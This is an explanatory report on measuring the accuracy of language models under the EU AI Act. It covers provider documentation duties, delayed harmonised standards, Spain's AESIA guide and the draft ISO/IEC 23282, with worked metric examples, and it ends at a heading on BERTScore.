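# Measuring the accuracy that the law requires of general-purpose language models

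## What the law requires and why free text is hard to score

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sorts AI systems by the risk they pose. It bans a few practices and sets requirements for a larger class, the high-risk systems, including risk management, accuracy and human oversight. A company that sells a high-risk system must make it accurate enough for its use, keep it that accurate, and tell the customer in figures how accurate it is.

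The Act specifies no metric for accuracy and sets no minimum. That is workable for a system that reads number plates, because each reading is right or wrong and the errors can be counted. It is much less clear how to measure the accuracy of a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because both its input and its output are free text. Two good summaries of the same CV, for example, may share almost no phrases.

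The Act divides its duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops a system and places it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority for anything other than private purposes. When a hospital buys a triage tool, the hospital is the deployer and the seller is usually the provider. Nearly all the duties on accuracy fall on the provider.

### What a provider has to write down

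The European Commission's help desk page *Article 15* gives the full text of the Act's central provision. Under paragraph 1, providers must design high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. A system that scores well at launch but later becomes less accurate can therefore break the rule.

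Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to work with metrology and benchmarking bodies to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. It requires no documentation from providers, but its presence suggests that the legislators knew the methods were missing. Paragraph 3 requires providers to declare the levels of accuracy, and the metrics behind them, in the instructions for use. Under paragraph 4, providers must take technical and organisational measures, such as backups or fail-safe plans, against errors, faults and inconsistencies, particularly those that arise when a system deals with people or other systems. If a system goes on learning after its sale, they must also guard against its biased outputs becoming its future inputs.

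The Act's closest guidance on what level of accuracy is "appropriate" is in its preamble, whose recitals are not binding but help courts to read the articles. *Recital 74*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, ties the level to the system's intended purpose and to the generally acknowledged state of the art. The intended purpose is the use the provider has in mind, as described in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation, so the provider partly determines the standard its own system must meet. The recital also refers to Union law on weighing and measuring instruments. That comparison fits language models poorly, because an inspector can check a shop scale against a certified kilogram but has no certified summary to check a model's summary against.

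Article 13(3)(b)(ii), quoted in *Natural Language Processing, Standardisation, and the EU AI Act* (Davenport, 2025), adds detail to the declaration. The instructions must state the level of accuracy, including its metrics, that the provider tested and validated the system against and that the customer can expect. They must also state any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect that level. For a CV summariser, these might include scanned documents or CVs in Maltese.

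The instructions go to the deployer. For the authorities there is a separate technical file, and Annex IV sets its minimum content. The file has to contain:

- the metrics the provider used to measure accuracy, with a description of the test data and signed, dated test reports;
- an explanation of why those metrics suit this particular system;
- the overall level of accuracy to expect for the intended purpose;
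- the degrees of accuracy for the specific persons or groups on whom the provider means the system to be used.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, lets smaller firms supply all this on a simplified form.

The figures for groups matter because overall accuracy can be high even when accuracy for one group is low. Suppose a screening tool is right for 97% of the applicants in a group that makes up nine tenths of the pool, and for 77% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is still 95%. The explanation of the metrics is probably the hardest item for anyone selling a language model, because any provider can produce a number, but it must also argue in writing that the number measures the right thing.

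### How a general-purpose model comes under Article 15

Article 15 applies to high-risk systems. A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform many distinct tasks and that others can build into many systems. Its maker has no obligations under Article 15 for the model itself, but Chapter V of the Act sets separate rules for general-purpose models.

Under Article 6, a system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that is covered by the EU product law in Annex I and needs third-party assessment, or if its use is listed in Annex III. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview includes CV-sorting software, exam scoring and credit scoring among its examples. Some Annex III systems are exempt because they pose no significant risk of harm. In practice, the classification depends almost entirely on how a system is used, and a general-purpose model has no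 particular use until someone applies it to a task.

The clearest case is integration, where a software firm licenses a model, adds prompts, a database and an interface for recruiters, and sells the result under its own name as a tool for ranking applicants. The firm is then the provider of a high-risk system, and Article 15 applies to the whole system, including the model. The firm must declare the system's accuracy level even though it did not train the model and often cannot inspect it.

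A user can also take on the provider's obligations. Under Article 25(1), this happens when someone changes the intended purpose of a system, expressly including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk. For example, if an employer screens job applicants with a general office assistant that its maker never offered for hiring, the employer may have to provide the accuracy figure.

The European Commission reads the Act as allowing a general-purpose system to be high-risk from the day its maker launches it. The *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a consultation text from May 2026, base classification on how the maker presents the product. If its terms, documentation and advertising describe the system as broadly applicable and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will deem the intended purpose to include those uses,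 particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service does not help if the maker's examples or positioning promote it. On this reading, the maker of an all-purpose chatbot must either rule out high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring across all its materials, or be ready to declare an accuracy level for them. The guidelines are a draft and would not be binding even in final form, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

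Article 53, in Chapter V, requires a model's maker to provide documentation to firms that want to build the model into their own systems. It must be good enough for those firms to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties. Annex XII lists the minimum: the tasks the maker intends the model for, the acceptable-use policy, the architecture and number of parameters, the input and output formats, the licence, the technical means of integration and some information on the training data. The list does not include an accuracy figure. Makers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones, must also document their evaluation results, but in a file for the authorities. Makers of free and open-source models without systemic risk need not supply the Article 53 documentation.

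Article 25 fills part of the gap. The version that the European Parliament and Council adopted in 2026 requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model inside it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply fully. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. Breaches now carry fines.

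The employer with the repurposed office assistant may get less help. The original provider must normally supply sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. But it owes none of this if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The exclusion that keeps the provider outside Article 15 can therefore leave the employer with an accuracy duty and no technical documentation to work from. The rule on written agreements has no such exception, and it is unclear how the two rules fit together. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

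### What "accuracy" means

The Act does not define accuracy. The closest thing to an official definition is in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which asks Europe's standards bodies to write the technical standards for Articles 9 to 15. In those standards, accuracy means the "capability of the AI system to perform the task" for which its developers designed it. The Commission warns against confusing this with statistical accuracy, which is narrower and is one of several possible metrics.

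The warning makes most sense for classification, where a system sorts cases into fixed classes. Take a medical test with two possible answers, ill and not ill. Every case lands in one of four boxes: true positive (TP: ill, and the test flags it), false positive (FP: healthy, but the test flags it), false negative (FN: ill, but the test misses it) and true negative (TN: healthy, and the test clears it). The usual metrics are ratios of these counts:

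- Statistical accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN), the share of all answers that are right.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged people who really are ill.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of ill people whom the test flags.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low whenever either of them is low.

Davenport shows the trap with a cancer that 1% of people have. One "test" always answers no. A real test finds every case but also flags 2% of the healthy. For 10,000 people, the counts work out like this:

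| | Always "no" | Real test |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 0 | 100 |
| False positives | 0 | 198 |
| False negatives | 100 | 0 |
| True negatives | 9,900 | 9,702 |
| Error rate | 1% | 1.98% |
| Statistical accuracy | 99% | 98.02% |
| Precision | undefined | 33.6% |
| Recall | 0% | 100% |
| F1 | 0% (by convention) | 50.3% |

The useless test scores best on statistical accuracy. Its recall reveals the problem, but recall can mislead too, because a test that flags everybody has 100% recall. The right measure depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Recall matters most in cancer screening, because a missed cancer can kill, while a false alarm means a second appointment. A tool that accuses job applicants of forging their diplomas needs high precision.

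The figures also depend on who takes the test. If 10% of people had the cancer, the real test would err in 1.8% of cases and the constant "no" in 10%. The same two tests would be equally accurate if slightly under 2% of people were ill, and below that share the constant "no" would be more accurate. A declared accuracy is therefore hard to use without a description of the people or cases it was measured on, which is a good reason for Article 13 to require disclosure of the circumstances that affect the figure.

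### Harmonised standards and the new dates

The Act leaves the choice of metrics and methods largely to harmonised standards. The Commission sends a request to CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, and their joint committee on AI drafts the standard. If the Commission finds that the draft meets the request, it publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal of the EU. A provider that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities assume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. Using the standard is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't use it must itself show that its system meets those requirements.

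The presumption of conformity applies only to the requirements a standard covers. Under the request, every standard must include an Annex Z that matches its clauses to provisions of the Act and identifies the relevant requirements it leaves out. For accuracy, the European Commission asks for specifications that require providers to select and declare metrics and levels, and to measure and validate them reliably, taking into account the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It also asks for metrics for particular kinds of system "where justified", but the request sets no minimum level of accuracy.

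Davenport gives the seat belt as an example of a good standard. The clip must not open under a stated force, and a laboratory tests this by pulling it with that force. He adds that any fixed test encourages teaching to the test, and cites the Dieselgate scandal, in which manufacturers in effect programmed cars to recognise the test track. A similar problem arises with language models when benchmark questions appear in the training data.

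CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines for the standards in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. By then, one harmonised standard, on quality management for AI providers, had come out, and the one on accuracy was still being drafted. The Commission's request for these standards expires on 28 February 2027. Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudswoman, has raised the openness of the drafting process with the Commission (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 27 November 2026). The Commission has not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models. It refers their makers to a code of practice, which gives no presumption of conformity.

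The delay is one of the reasons that the European Parliament and Council give for moving the dates. Article 15 now applies from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use under Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk through product law under Annex I. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. (Sources differ on when the amendment passed. The European Parliament Research Service gives 29 May 2026, but the Official Journal text records Parliament's position on 16 June, the Council's decision on 29 June and signature on 8 July, which is also the date in EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Publication followed on 24 July, and the amendment took effect on 27 July.)

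A system already on the market when its date arrives is exempt from the rules until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The amendment does not settle whether replacing the underlying language model with a newer one counts as a significant design change.

### Why free text breaks the metrics

All the metrics in the table are calculated from a count of right and wrong answers. Open-ended output does not come with such a count. It is free text for which many different answers can be right, wrong or partly right.

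Suppose a recruitment assistant summarises CVs, and the tester's model answer for one of them is "The applicant has five years of nursing experience". The assistant writes "She worked as a nurse from 2019 to 2024", which is correct but shares no word with the model answer. "The applicant has two years of nursing experience" is wrong but shares seven words out of eight. Several long-established metrics score text by overlapping words, and would rank these two the wrong way round. Testers can reduce the problem by writing several model answers for each question, though they can't write down every acceptable summary of a CV. According to Davenport, the draft international standard for language systems would have anyone who uses such a metric state whether they used several model answers, and how many.

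Answers can also be partly right. A summary may contain nine true statements and one invented degree. It fails if it is marked as a whole, but scores 90% if each statement is marked separately. Neither result reflects how serious the error is. The invented degree may decide who gets the interview, while a wrong hobby would have done no harm.

A more basic problem is that free text has no fixed labels. Calculating statistical accuracy requires counting true negatives, the cases that the system correctly left alone. For a written summary, those would be all the false statements that the model could have made but did not, and their number is unlimited. Calculating recall requires a complete list of what the text should have mentioned, so somebody must first decide what belongs in a good summary. Precision, the share of statements that are true, is the easiest of the three to apply, but a model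 can raise it by writing very little.

Language models also tend to give different output on each run, because they usually pick each next word partly at random. Suppose two models both score 80% on a single run of a test, but the first always gets the same 80% of the questions right, while the second has an 80% chance of getting each question right. If the provider asks each question five times, the first model will be right all five times on 80% of the questions, and the second on about 33% (0.8⁵). Article 15(1) requires consistent performance as well as an appropriate level of accuracy, but a provider that runs its test only once cannot distinguish these two models.

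Finally, the Commission's definition of accuracy assumes a task, but a general-purpose model has no single task. Davenport writes that "we need 'tasks' as well as 'metrics'". A model may translate well, summarise passably and do badly at judging whether a candidate meets a job's legal requirements. One figure for the whole model would average its performance on these tasks in proportions that match no customer's use. Since Recital 74 ties the appropriate level of accuracy to the intended purpose, a provider that sells an assistant both for ranking applicants and for summarising their interviews will need at least two figures, and quite possibly two metrics.

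## The general European accuracy standard and Spain's interim guide

A standard that explains how to choose an accuracy metric would help a provider that has to make that choice and justify it in writing. CEN and CENELEC are writing one for all high-risk systems, but they have reorganised the work more than once and the text is confidential. In the meantime, Spain's AI supervisory agency has issued a public guide. Language models are only a small part of what either document has to cover.

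### From one framework to separate parts

The accuracy standard began as part of a single "AI trustworthiness framework" planned by JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC on AI. The framework was to cover five items in the Commission's request: logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The list comes from *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, an undated StandICT.eu call for volunteers, whose author was "urgently looking for experts" in accuracy and robustness.

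In February 2025 the European Commission reviewed all the draft standards for the Act. It later told the European Ombudsman that the main problems were the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. After the review, the committee divided the framework into Part 1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight, and Part 2, numbered prEN 18229-2, which covers accuracy and robustness ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, gives 15 May 2025 as the start date of Part 2.

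The draft of Part 2 seems to have been delayed. It seemed close to publication at the end of 2025, but DIN now dates it to January 2027. Serbia's standards institute, ISS, records a comment period that closed on 6 January 2026, which was probably the committee's internal ballot. The committee expected to open the text to public comment on 11 February, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce.

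Two new projects began on 4 August 2026. DIN lists them as prEN 18229-4, "Accuracy", and prEN 18229-5, "Robustness", but shows no draft for either.

Part 2 has probably become the transparency standard under an outdated title. DIN still lists it as "Accuracy and robustness", but the abstract describes a document about transparency. That abstract is almost identical to the one for Part 4 in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, with "transparency" in place of "accuracy". The numbering would also fit if the committee now gives each of the five items its own part, in the order of the Commission's request, because transparency would then be Part 2, accuracy Part 4 and robustness Part 5. No public source confirms this, however, and the abstract could be a clerical error.

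Nobody has published a reason for the split either. Giving each requirement its own part would partly address the Commission's complaint about structure and scope. But anyone who looks up prEN 18229-2 for the accuracy rules, as older documents advise, may now find the wrong draft.

The timetable is tight, because Part 4 does not appear to have reached public comment and the Commission's request expires in February 2027. The quality management standard took less than a year to go from the end of public comment to publication. Comments closed on 22 January 2026, and Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists the standard as published in 2026. CEN's *Improving the EN Development Process*, which takes effect in stages from the last quarter of 2026, may help. Under it, a standard normally goes straight to publication after a successful public enquiry, with a further vote only if the committee makes technical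 changes. An accuracy standard could therefore still arrive before December 2027, when Article 15 starts to apply, although the Commission would also have to assess it and cite it in the Official Journal.

The Commission has said that it could issue guidance if the standard comes too late. Article 41 of the Act also allows it to adopt its own technical rules, called "common specifications", but the Commission said in its reply to the Ombudsman that it was not planning any.

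### What outsiders can know about the draft

The abstracts of Part 2 and Part 4 reveal very little about the accuracy requirements. The Part 4 abstract lists terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for accuracy, not specific to any sector. The original Part 2 abstract described "high-level horizontal requirements" and a method for adapting them to particular applications. The newer Part 4 abstract omits both, which might mean the requirements will be more specific, but one sentence is weak evidence. Neither abstract describes how a provider should select, measure, validate or document a metric, or mentions a threshold.

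Under the Commission's checklist for reviewing standards, the standard must be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. Its tests must be reproducible and able to show compliance in an objectively verifiable way. Its requirements must concern the product, not the competence of the company that makes it.

Those criteria are hard to meet for accuracy across all sectors. Requiring every provider to report F1 would be clear, but useless for a system that writes summaries. If providers instead had to pick a suitable metric, the rule would cover summaries but leave much room for arbitrary choices. The committee could also prescribe how providers choose a metric and what evidence they keep. A numerical minimum seems unlikely, since the Commission's request does not ask for one and the acceptable number of errors is arguably a value choice. However, no outsider can check this against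 the draft.

CEN and CENELEC's internal rules restrict working documents to the bodies that take part in the work. The Commission argues that it must refuse requests for preparatory papers because disclosure would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. In March 2024, the Court of Justice ruled that there is an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission holds that a draft is not yet part of EU law because it has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites it. Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudswoman, disagreed that this settles the matter. In a letter to the Commission's president, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she noted that the Court had taken no position on agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

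Her inquiry followed a complaint in July 2025 by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that wants the committee to publish its minutes, working documents and experts' affiliations. The group says that large technology companies dominate the work. The Commission replied that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts in a survey by the committee's own inclusiveness group. Outsiders cannot verify either statement, and even the committee's internal platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. The experts' affiliations matter for accuracy in particular because favouring precision over recall, or the reverse, determines who is harmed by a system's mistakes.

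Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026. In the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before it approves them. But she asked the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open, and added a series of non-binding suggestions. For now, the public can take part mainly through the public enquiry, when anyone in a member country can read a draft and comment on it through the national standards body.

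### Spain's guide for the interim

Spain's agency for the supervision of AI, AESIA (2025), published its accuracy guide in a version dated 10 December 2025. The guide came out of Spain's pilot "sandbox", a scheme in which companies work through the Act's requirements together with the authorities. It has no legal force, and AESIA offers it as practical advice until harmonised standards exist. It recommends roughly this procedure:

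1. Keep the test data separate from the data for training and tuning, and make it representative of the intended purpose.
2. Choose metrics that fit the intended purpose and address the dangers identified in the risk analysis, and record the reasons.
3. Choose a suitable objective function, the quantity that the system learns to maximise or minimise in training.
4. Compare the system with baseline models. A trivial one that always predicts the most common class helps to interpret the metric, but should not be the only comparison.
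5. Check whether differences between models are statistically significant.
6. Ideally, attach a measure of uncertainty to every output.
7. Record accuracy while the system is in use, display it to the deployer, and alert a person when the system cannot guarantee its minimum level.

Most of this is ordinary good practice in machine learning, and it would prevent some bad declarations. Step 4 alone would expose a cancer test that always answers no. AESIA also recommends a "model card", a short public description of a model. In it, the provider explains its decision thresholds and how it calculated each figure, for example as an average of five runs. That would be an improvement for language models, because their answers vary from run to run.

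The provider sets the minimum level in step 7. AESIA requires the provider to justify its metrics by purpose and risk, but gives no figure that a system must reach.

Step 7 is also hard, because a dashboard can only show accuracy if somebody keeps finding out the right answers. A recruiter who rejects an applicant because of a bad summary may never learn that the summary was wrong.

In Spanish, the Act's word for accuracy is *precisión*, which is also the usual name for the metric precision. The English version of AESIA's guide translates both as "accuracy", so a precision-recall curve becomes an "accuracy-recall curve". Anyone who copies a metric from the guide should check which of the two it refers to.

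### False police reports and the area under the ROC curve

AESIA's first worked example is a system that reads a report made to the police and estimates the probability that it is false. The main risk is that the system will class a genuine report as false and the person who made it will not get proper treatment. The imagined provider treats the task as binary classification and chooses the area under the ROC curve as one of its metrics.

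ROC stands for "receiver operating characteristic". The system gives each report a score, and the police pick a threshold above which they treat a report as suspicious. A low threshold catches more false reports but also flags more genuine ones. The ROC curve shows this trade-off at every threshold. Its vertical axis is the share of false reports flagged, and its horizontal axis is the share of genuine reports flagged.

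Suppose that three false reports score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four genuine ones score 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. (The numbers in this example and those below are illustrations, not AESIA's.)

| Flag every report that scores at least | False reports flagged | Genuine reports flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 4 |
| 0.8 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 4 |
| 0.7 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 4 |
| 0.4 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 4 |
| 0.1 | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 |

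The area under the resulting curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen false report scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine one. Here the false report scores higher in 10 of the 12 possible pairs, so the area is about 0.83. The area is 1 for a perfect system and about 0.5 for one that guesses at random.

The area is useful for comparing models before anyone has fixed a threshold, and it does not depend on how common false reports are. But the risk in AESIA's example depends on both the threshold and the share of reports that are false. A system with an area of about 0.93 could, at the chosen threshold, flag 80% of false reports and 10% of genuine ones. If 50 of 1,000 reports are false, it will flag 40 false reports and 95 genuine ones. About 70% of the people whose reports are flagged will have told the truth, and this share cannot be calculated from the declared 0.93 alone.

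AESIA's guide partly deals with this. The hypothetical provider in its example adds the confusion matrix, the table of true and false positives and negatives, which would show the 95 genuine reports. The annex on metrics also recommends the precision-recall curve over the ROC curve when one class is much rarer than the other, as may well be the case here. A provider that followed the example but skipped the annex could easily declare the less informative number.

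The provider in the example also adds two fairness criteria. Accuracy equity means the system separates false from genuine reports equally well in different groups. Predictive parity means a flagged report is equally likely to be false whichever group the person belongs to. These criteria would help provide the group figures that Annex IV requires.

### Promotions and discounted cumulative gain

AESIA's second example is a system that ranks employees for promotion. A ranking can be partly right, so the provider in the example chooses discounted cumulative gain (DCG), a metric from search engine research that gives higher scores when the best candidates are near the top.

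Each candidate has a grade for suitability. The metric divides the grade by a discount that grows with the candidate's place in the list, and adds up the results:

DCG = grade₁ / log₂(2) + grade₂ / log₂(3) + grade₃ / log₂(4) + …

Say four employees deserve grades of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the system swaps the top two and the bottom two:

| Place | Discount | Grade in system's order | Gain | Grade in ideal order | Gain |
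|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2 | 2.00 | 3 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 3 | 1.89 | 2 | 1.26 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 0 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 2.32 | 1 | 0.43 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Total | | | 4.32 | | 4.76 |

A customer can't interpret a DCG of 4.32 on its own, because the figure grows with the length of the list and the size of the grades. Providers therefore usually divide it by the ideal total, which gives a normalised score of 0.91 here. Despite this high score, the system has recommended the wrong person if there is only one post to fill. The worst possible order of these four people would still score 0.61, and random orders would average 0.81, so a reader without a baseline, as in step 4, would badly overrate the system. With a single post, scoring only the first place would be less misleading, and gives 2/3, or 0.67.

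The grades most likely come from past promotions or managers' ratings. If managers used to overlook good candidates, a system that copies their decisions will get a high score. AESIA lists this "historical bias" among the biases to avoid, but the metric cannot detect it.

The promotion example also shows how steps 5 and 6 might work. The provider groups its test data by professional sector and compares models with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The test takes the difference between two models in each sector, ranks the differences by size, and checks whether the ranks favour one model more than chance would explain. It suits data that do not follow a normal distribution, but it needs enough sectors. With five, even a model that wins in every sector has a two-sided p-value of 0.0625, above the usual threshold of 0.05. With six, the value falls to 0.031. A significant result shows only that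 one model is probably better than the other, and both may still be too inaccurate for decisions about people's careers.

For the uncertainty measure, the provider runs several models together and derives a confidence value from their responses. This value is useful only if high confidence goes with fewer errors, which is a matter of calibration.

### Perplexity and free text

One example system outputs a probability and the other a ranking. Neither generates text, so the examples don't address the difficulty of measuring the accuracy of generated text, which a provider of a chatbot or a CV summariser faces. AESIA comes closest to addressing it in the police example, where the provider adds perplexity to its model card as an accuracy metric because the system processes text.

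Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a given text. The model reads the text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and assigns a probability to each token that actually comes next. For a text of N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N:

Perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

If the probabilities of four tokens are 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is about 2.8. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that gave every token a probability of 1 would score 1.

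Perplexity is lower for likelier wording, but a likely statement may be false. Suppose an applicant has a degree in midwifery. A model assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of the words in "She holds a degree in", then 0.4 to "nursing" and 0.01 to "midwifery". Counting each word as one token, the false sentence has a perplexity of 2.1 and the true one 3.8. A good model given her CV would assign "midwifery" a much higher probability, and models with lower perplexity tend to be more capable. But the score is an average over all the words, most of which carry little factual content, so a long summary with one invented degree can still have a very low perplexity.

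More fundamentally, testers normally calculate perplexity on existing text, so the score does not involve any answer the system wrote. In the police example, it would show how predictable the wording of the reports is, not whether the system classifies them correctly. A genuine report in unusual Spanish, perhaps from someone who learned the language late, could have a high perplexity. The provider could reasonably use the figure to detect reports that differ from its training data, but should not declare it to the police as the system's accuracy. Scores are also not directly comparable between models that divide words into tokens differently.

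AESIA's annex on metrics has one short entry on language models. Besides perplexity, it names these:

- Word error rate, for speech recognition: the number of wrong, missing and extra words, divided by the number of words in a correct transcript. Word accuracy is the same idea expressed as a success rate.
- Language model probability, which is closely related to perplexity.
- BLEU and METEOR, which compare a translation with one or more reference translations. BLEU counts matching sequences of words, while METEOR can also match synonyms and different forms of a word.
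- NIST LRE, which is a series of evaluations of how well systems recognise the language being spoken, and not a metric for written answers at all.

None of these metrics measures whether a generated statement is true. Word error rate, BLEU and METEOR all compare wording, so they would give a higher score to the wrong summary of the nurse's CV than to the correct one.

AESIA says that its list is not exhaustive, and elsewhere tells providers to consider metrics for particular tasks, such as translation, reading comprehension and summarisation. It also names LSTM, BERT and GPT-1 to GPT-3 as baselines for language systems. The newest of these, GPT-3, dates from 2020, so a provider that compared its product only with them would learn little about whether the product meets the current state of the art, the standard set in Recital 74.

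The maker of a CV summariser could still follow much of the procedure. It could identify invented qualifications as the main risk, collect a representative set of CVs, run each one several times and compare the results with those of a simpler tool. But it would have no rule for marking the summaries. ISO/IEC 23282, the draft international standard for evaluating language systems, is meant to help developers choose one.

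## The draft standard for language systems, task by task

ISO/IEC 23282, "Evaluation methods for accurate natural language processing systems", is further along than the general accuracy standard, and outsiders can read it. Natural language processing means any handling of human language by a computer, from spelling correction to chatbots. ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations, are developing the standard in parallel with CEN and CENELEC. According to DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the German public could comment on the draft from 4 September to 4 November 2026. DIN still lists the text as a draft and sells it from €229.30. Finland's standards body, SFS (2026), let anyone who registered read it and comment over almost the same weeks.

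The draft's table of contents is free to read, and James Davenport's slides from September 2025 quote several clauses. Davenport convenes the working group responsible for the draft on the European side, but the slides give his personal views. The draft was "still very much 'work in progress'" at the time, and a further round of committee comments closed on 13 December 2025, according to ISS, so the clauses he quotes may have been reworded.

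### From task to prototype to metric

The Commission defines accuracy as the capability to perform a task, so measuring accuracy requires naming the task first. A companion document, ISO/IEC TR 23281, catalogues tasks for this purpose. ISO's *Overview of AI tasks and functionalities related to natural language processing* describes its contents as the tasks, their competing names and variants, and the ways they combine. TR 23281 is still a committee draft and, as a technical report, contains no requirements. Davenport lists eight families of tasks, including document analysis, user interaction and text generation.

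The structure of the main draft, in the contents list from DIN, implies roughly this procedure for a provider:

1. Name the task, with the help of TR 23281.
2. Reduce it to a prototype, a general type of output that many tasks share.
3. Choose among automated metrics, human evaluation protocols, and criteria for quality or error.
4. Check the further advice for the particular task, run the test on suitable data, and report the settings.

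The sister draft for computer vision, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), explains the reasoning behind this. It says the task is abstract enough to ignore the details of each use case but specific enough to determine how to evaluate a system, while a single universal metric would give misleading or even meaningless results. It also says ISO/IEC 23282 covers language "in a similar way".

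The table shows six of the nine prototypes, with the automated metrics that have headings in the draft. The recruitment examples are illustrations.

| Prototype | Example in a recruitment tool | Automated metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Categorisation | Decide which language a CV is in | Accuracy, precision, recall, F1 |
| Sequence labelling | Mark the employers' names in a CV | Accuracy, precision, recall, F1 |
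| Set formation | Group similar CVs | Purity, Rand score and others |
| Ranking | Put applicants in order | Precision, recall and F1 for the first K places |
| Sequence generation | Summarise a CV | BLEU, ROUGE, perplexity, word error rate, BERTScore, COMET |
| Structure generation | Turn a CV into a structured profile | No separate headings |

The choice of metric can matter a lot. In the promotion example in Spain's guide, a list with the top two employees swapped scored 0.91 on discounted cumulative gain, a metric for which the ranking prototype has no heading. If there is one post and only the best candidate counts as correct, the same list has a precision of 0 for first place.

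Even language identification, an easy task, leaves questions open. The provider chooses the list of languages, so the customer has to check whether Flemish and Dutch, for example, count as one language or two. Davenport also doubts that a standard could set the amount of test text for each language. He can tell English from French with five words, but telling American from British English is much harder. He called the question "currently an unknown area" and asked for ideas.

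### BLEU and ROUGE count shared words

For a CV summariser, the relevant prototype is sequence generation, and most of its metrics compare the output with a reference text that a person wrote. A legal sentence shows what they reward. Suppose the reference is "The employer shall delete the data of rejected applicants within six months", and two systems produce these:

- Output A: "The employer shall not delete the data of rejected applicants within six months."
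- Output B: "Within half a year an employer must erase unsuccessful candidates' details."

Output A reverses the duty. Output B is right. The calculations below ignore capitals and punctuation.

BLEU, which IBM researchers devised for machine translation in 2002, counts n-grams, or runs of n successive words. For each length from one to four, it takes the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. A repeated n-gram counts no more often than it occurs in the reference, so an output of "the the the" gains little. Output A shares 12 of its 13 single words, 10 of its 12 pairs, 8 of its 11 triples and 6 of its 10 runs of four. BLEU is the geometric mean of these shares, times a brevity penalty (BP):

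BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4) = 1 × (12/13 × 10/12 × 8/11 × 6/10)^(1/4) = 0.761

People usually multiply the result by 100, so output A scores 76.1. The penalty is 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference, and e^(1 − r/c) if it is shorter, where r is the length of the reference and c that of the output. Without it, the fragment "The employer shall delete" would get full marks. With it, the fragment scores 13.5. Output B scores 0, because it shares no pair of words with the reference. (Some software adds small amounts to the counts to avoid zeros.)

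ROUGE is a family of metrics that Chin-Yew Lin introduced for summaries in 2004. Whereas BLEU measures precision, ROUGE began as a measure of recall, the share of the reference that turns up in the output. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs. ROUGE-L looks for the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. Testers now often combine precision and recall into F1:

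| Metric | Output A (wrong) | Output B (right) |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 76.1 | 0 |
| ROUGE-1, F1 | 0.96 | 0.17 |
| ROUGE-2, F1 | 0.87 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L, F1 | 0.96 | 0.09 |

Output A has perfect recall on both ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L because it contains every word of the reference in order. Using several reference sentences would improve the scoring of output B but not of output A, because "not" is one word among thirteen and the metrics weight every word equally. This equal weighting is a serious problem for a tool that summarises legal duties, though it may matter little when comparing two translation systems over thousands of sentences.

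### BERTScore and COMET compare meaning, up to a point

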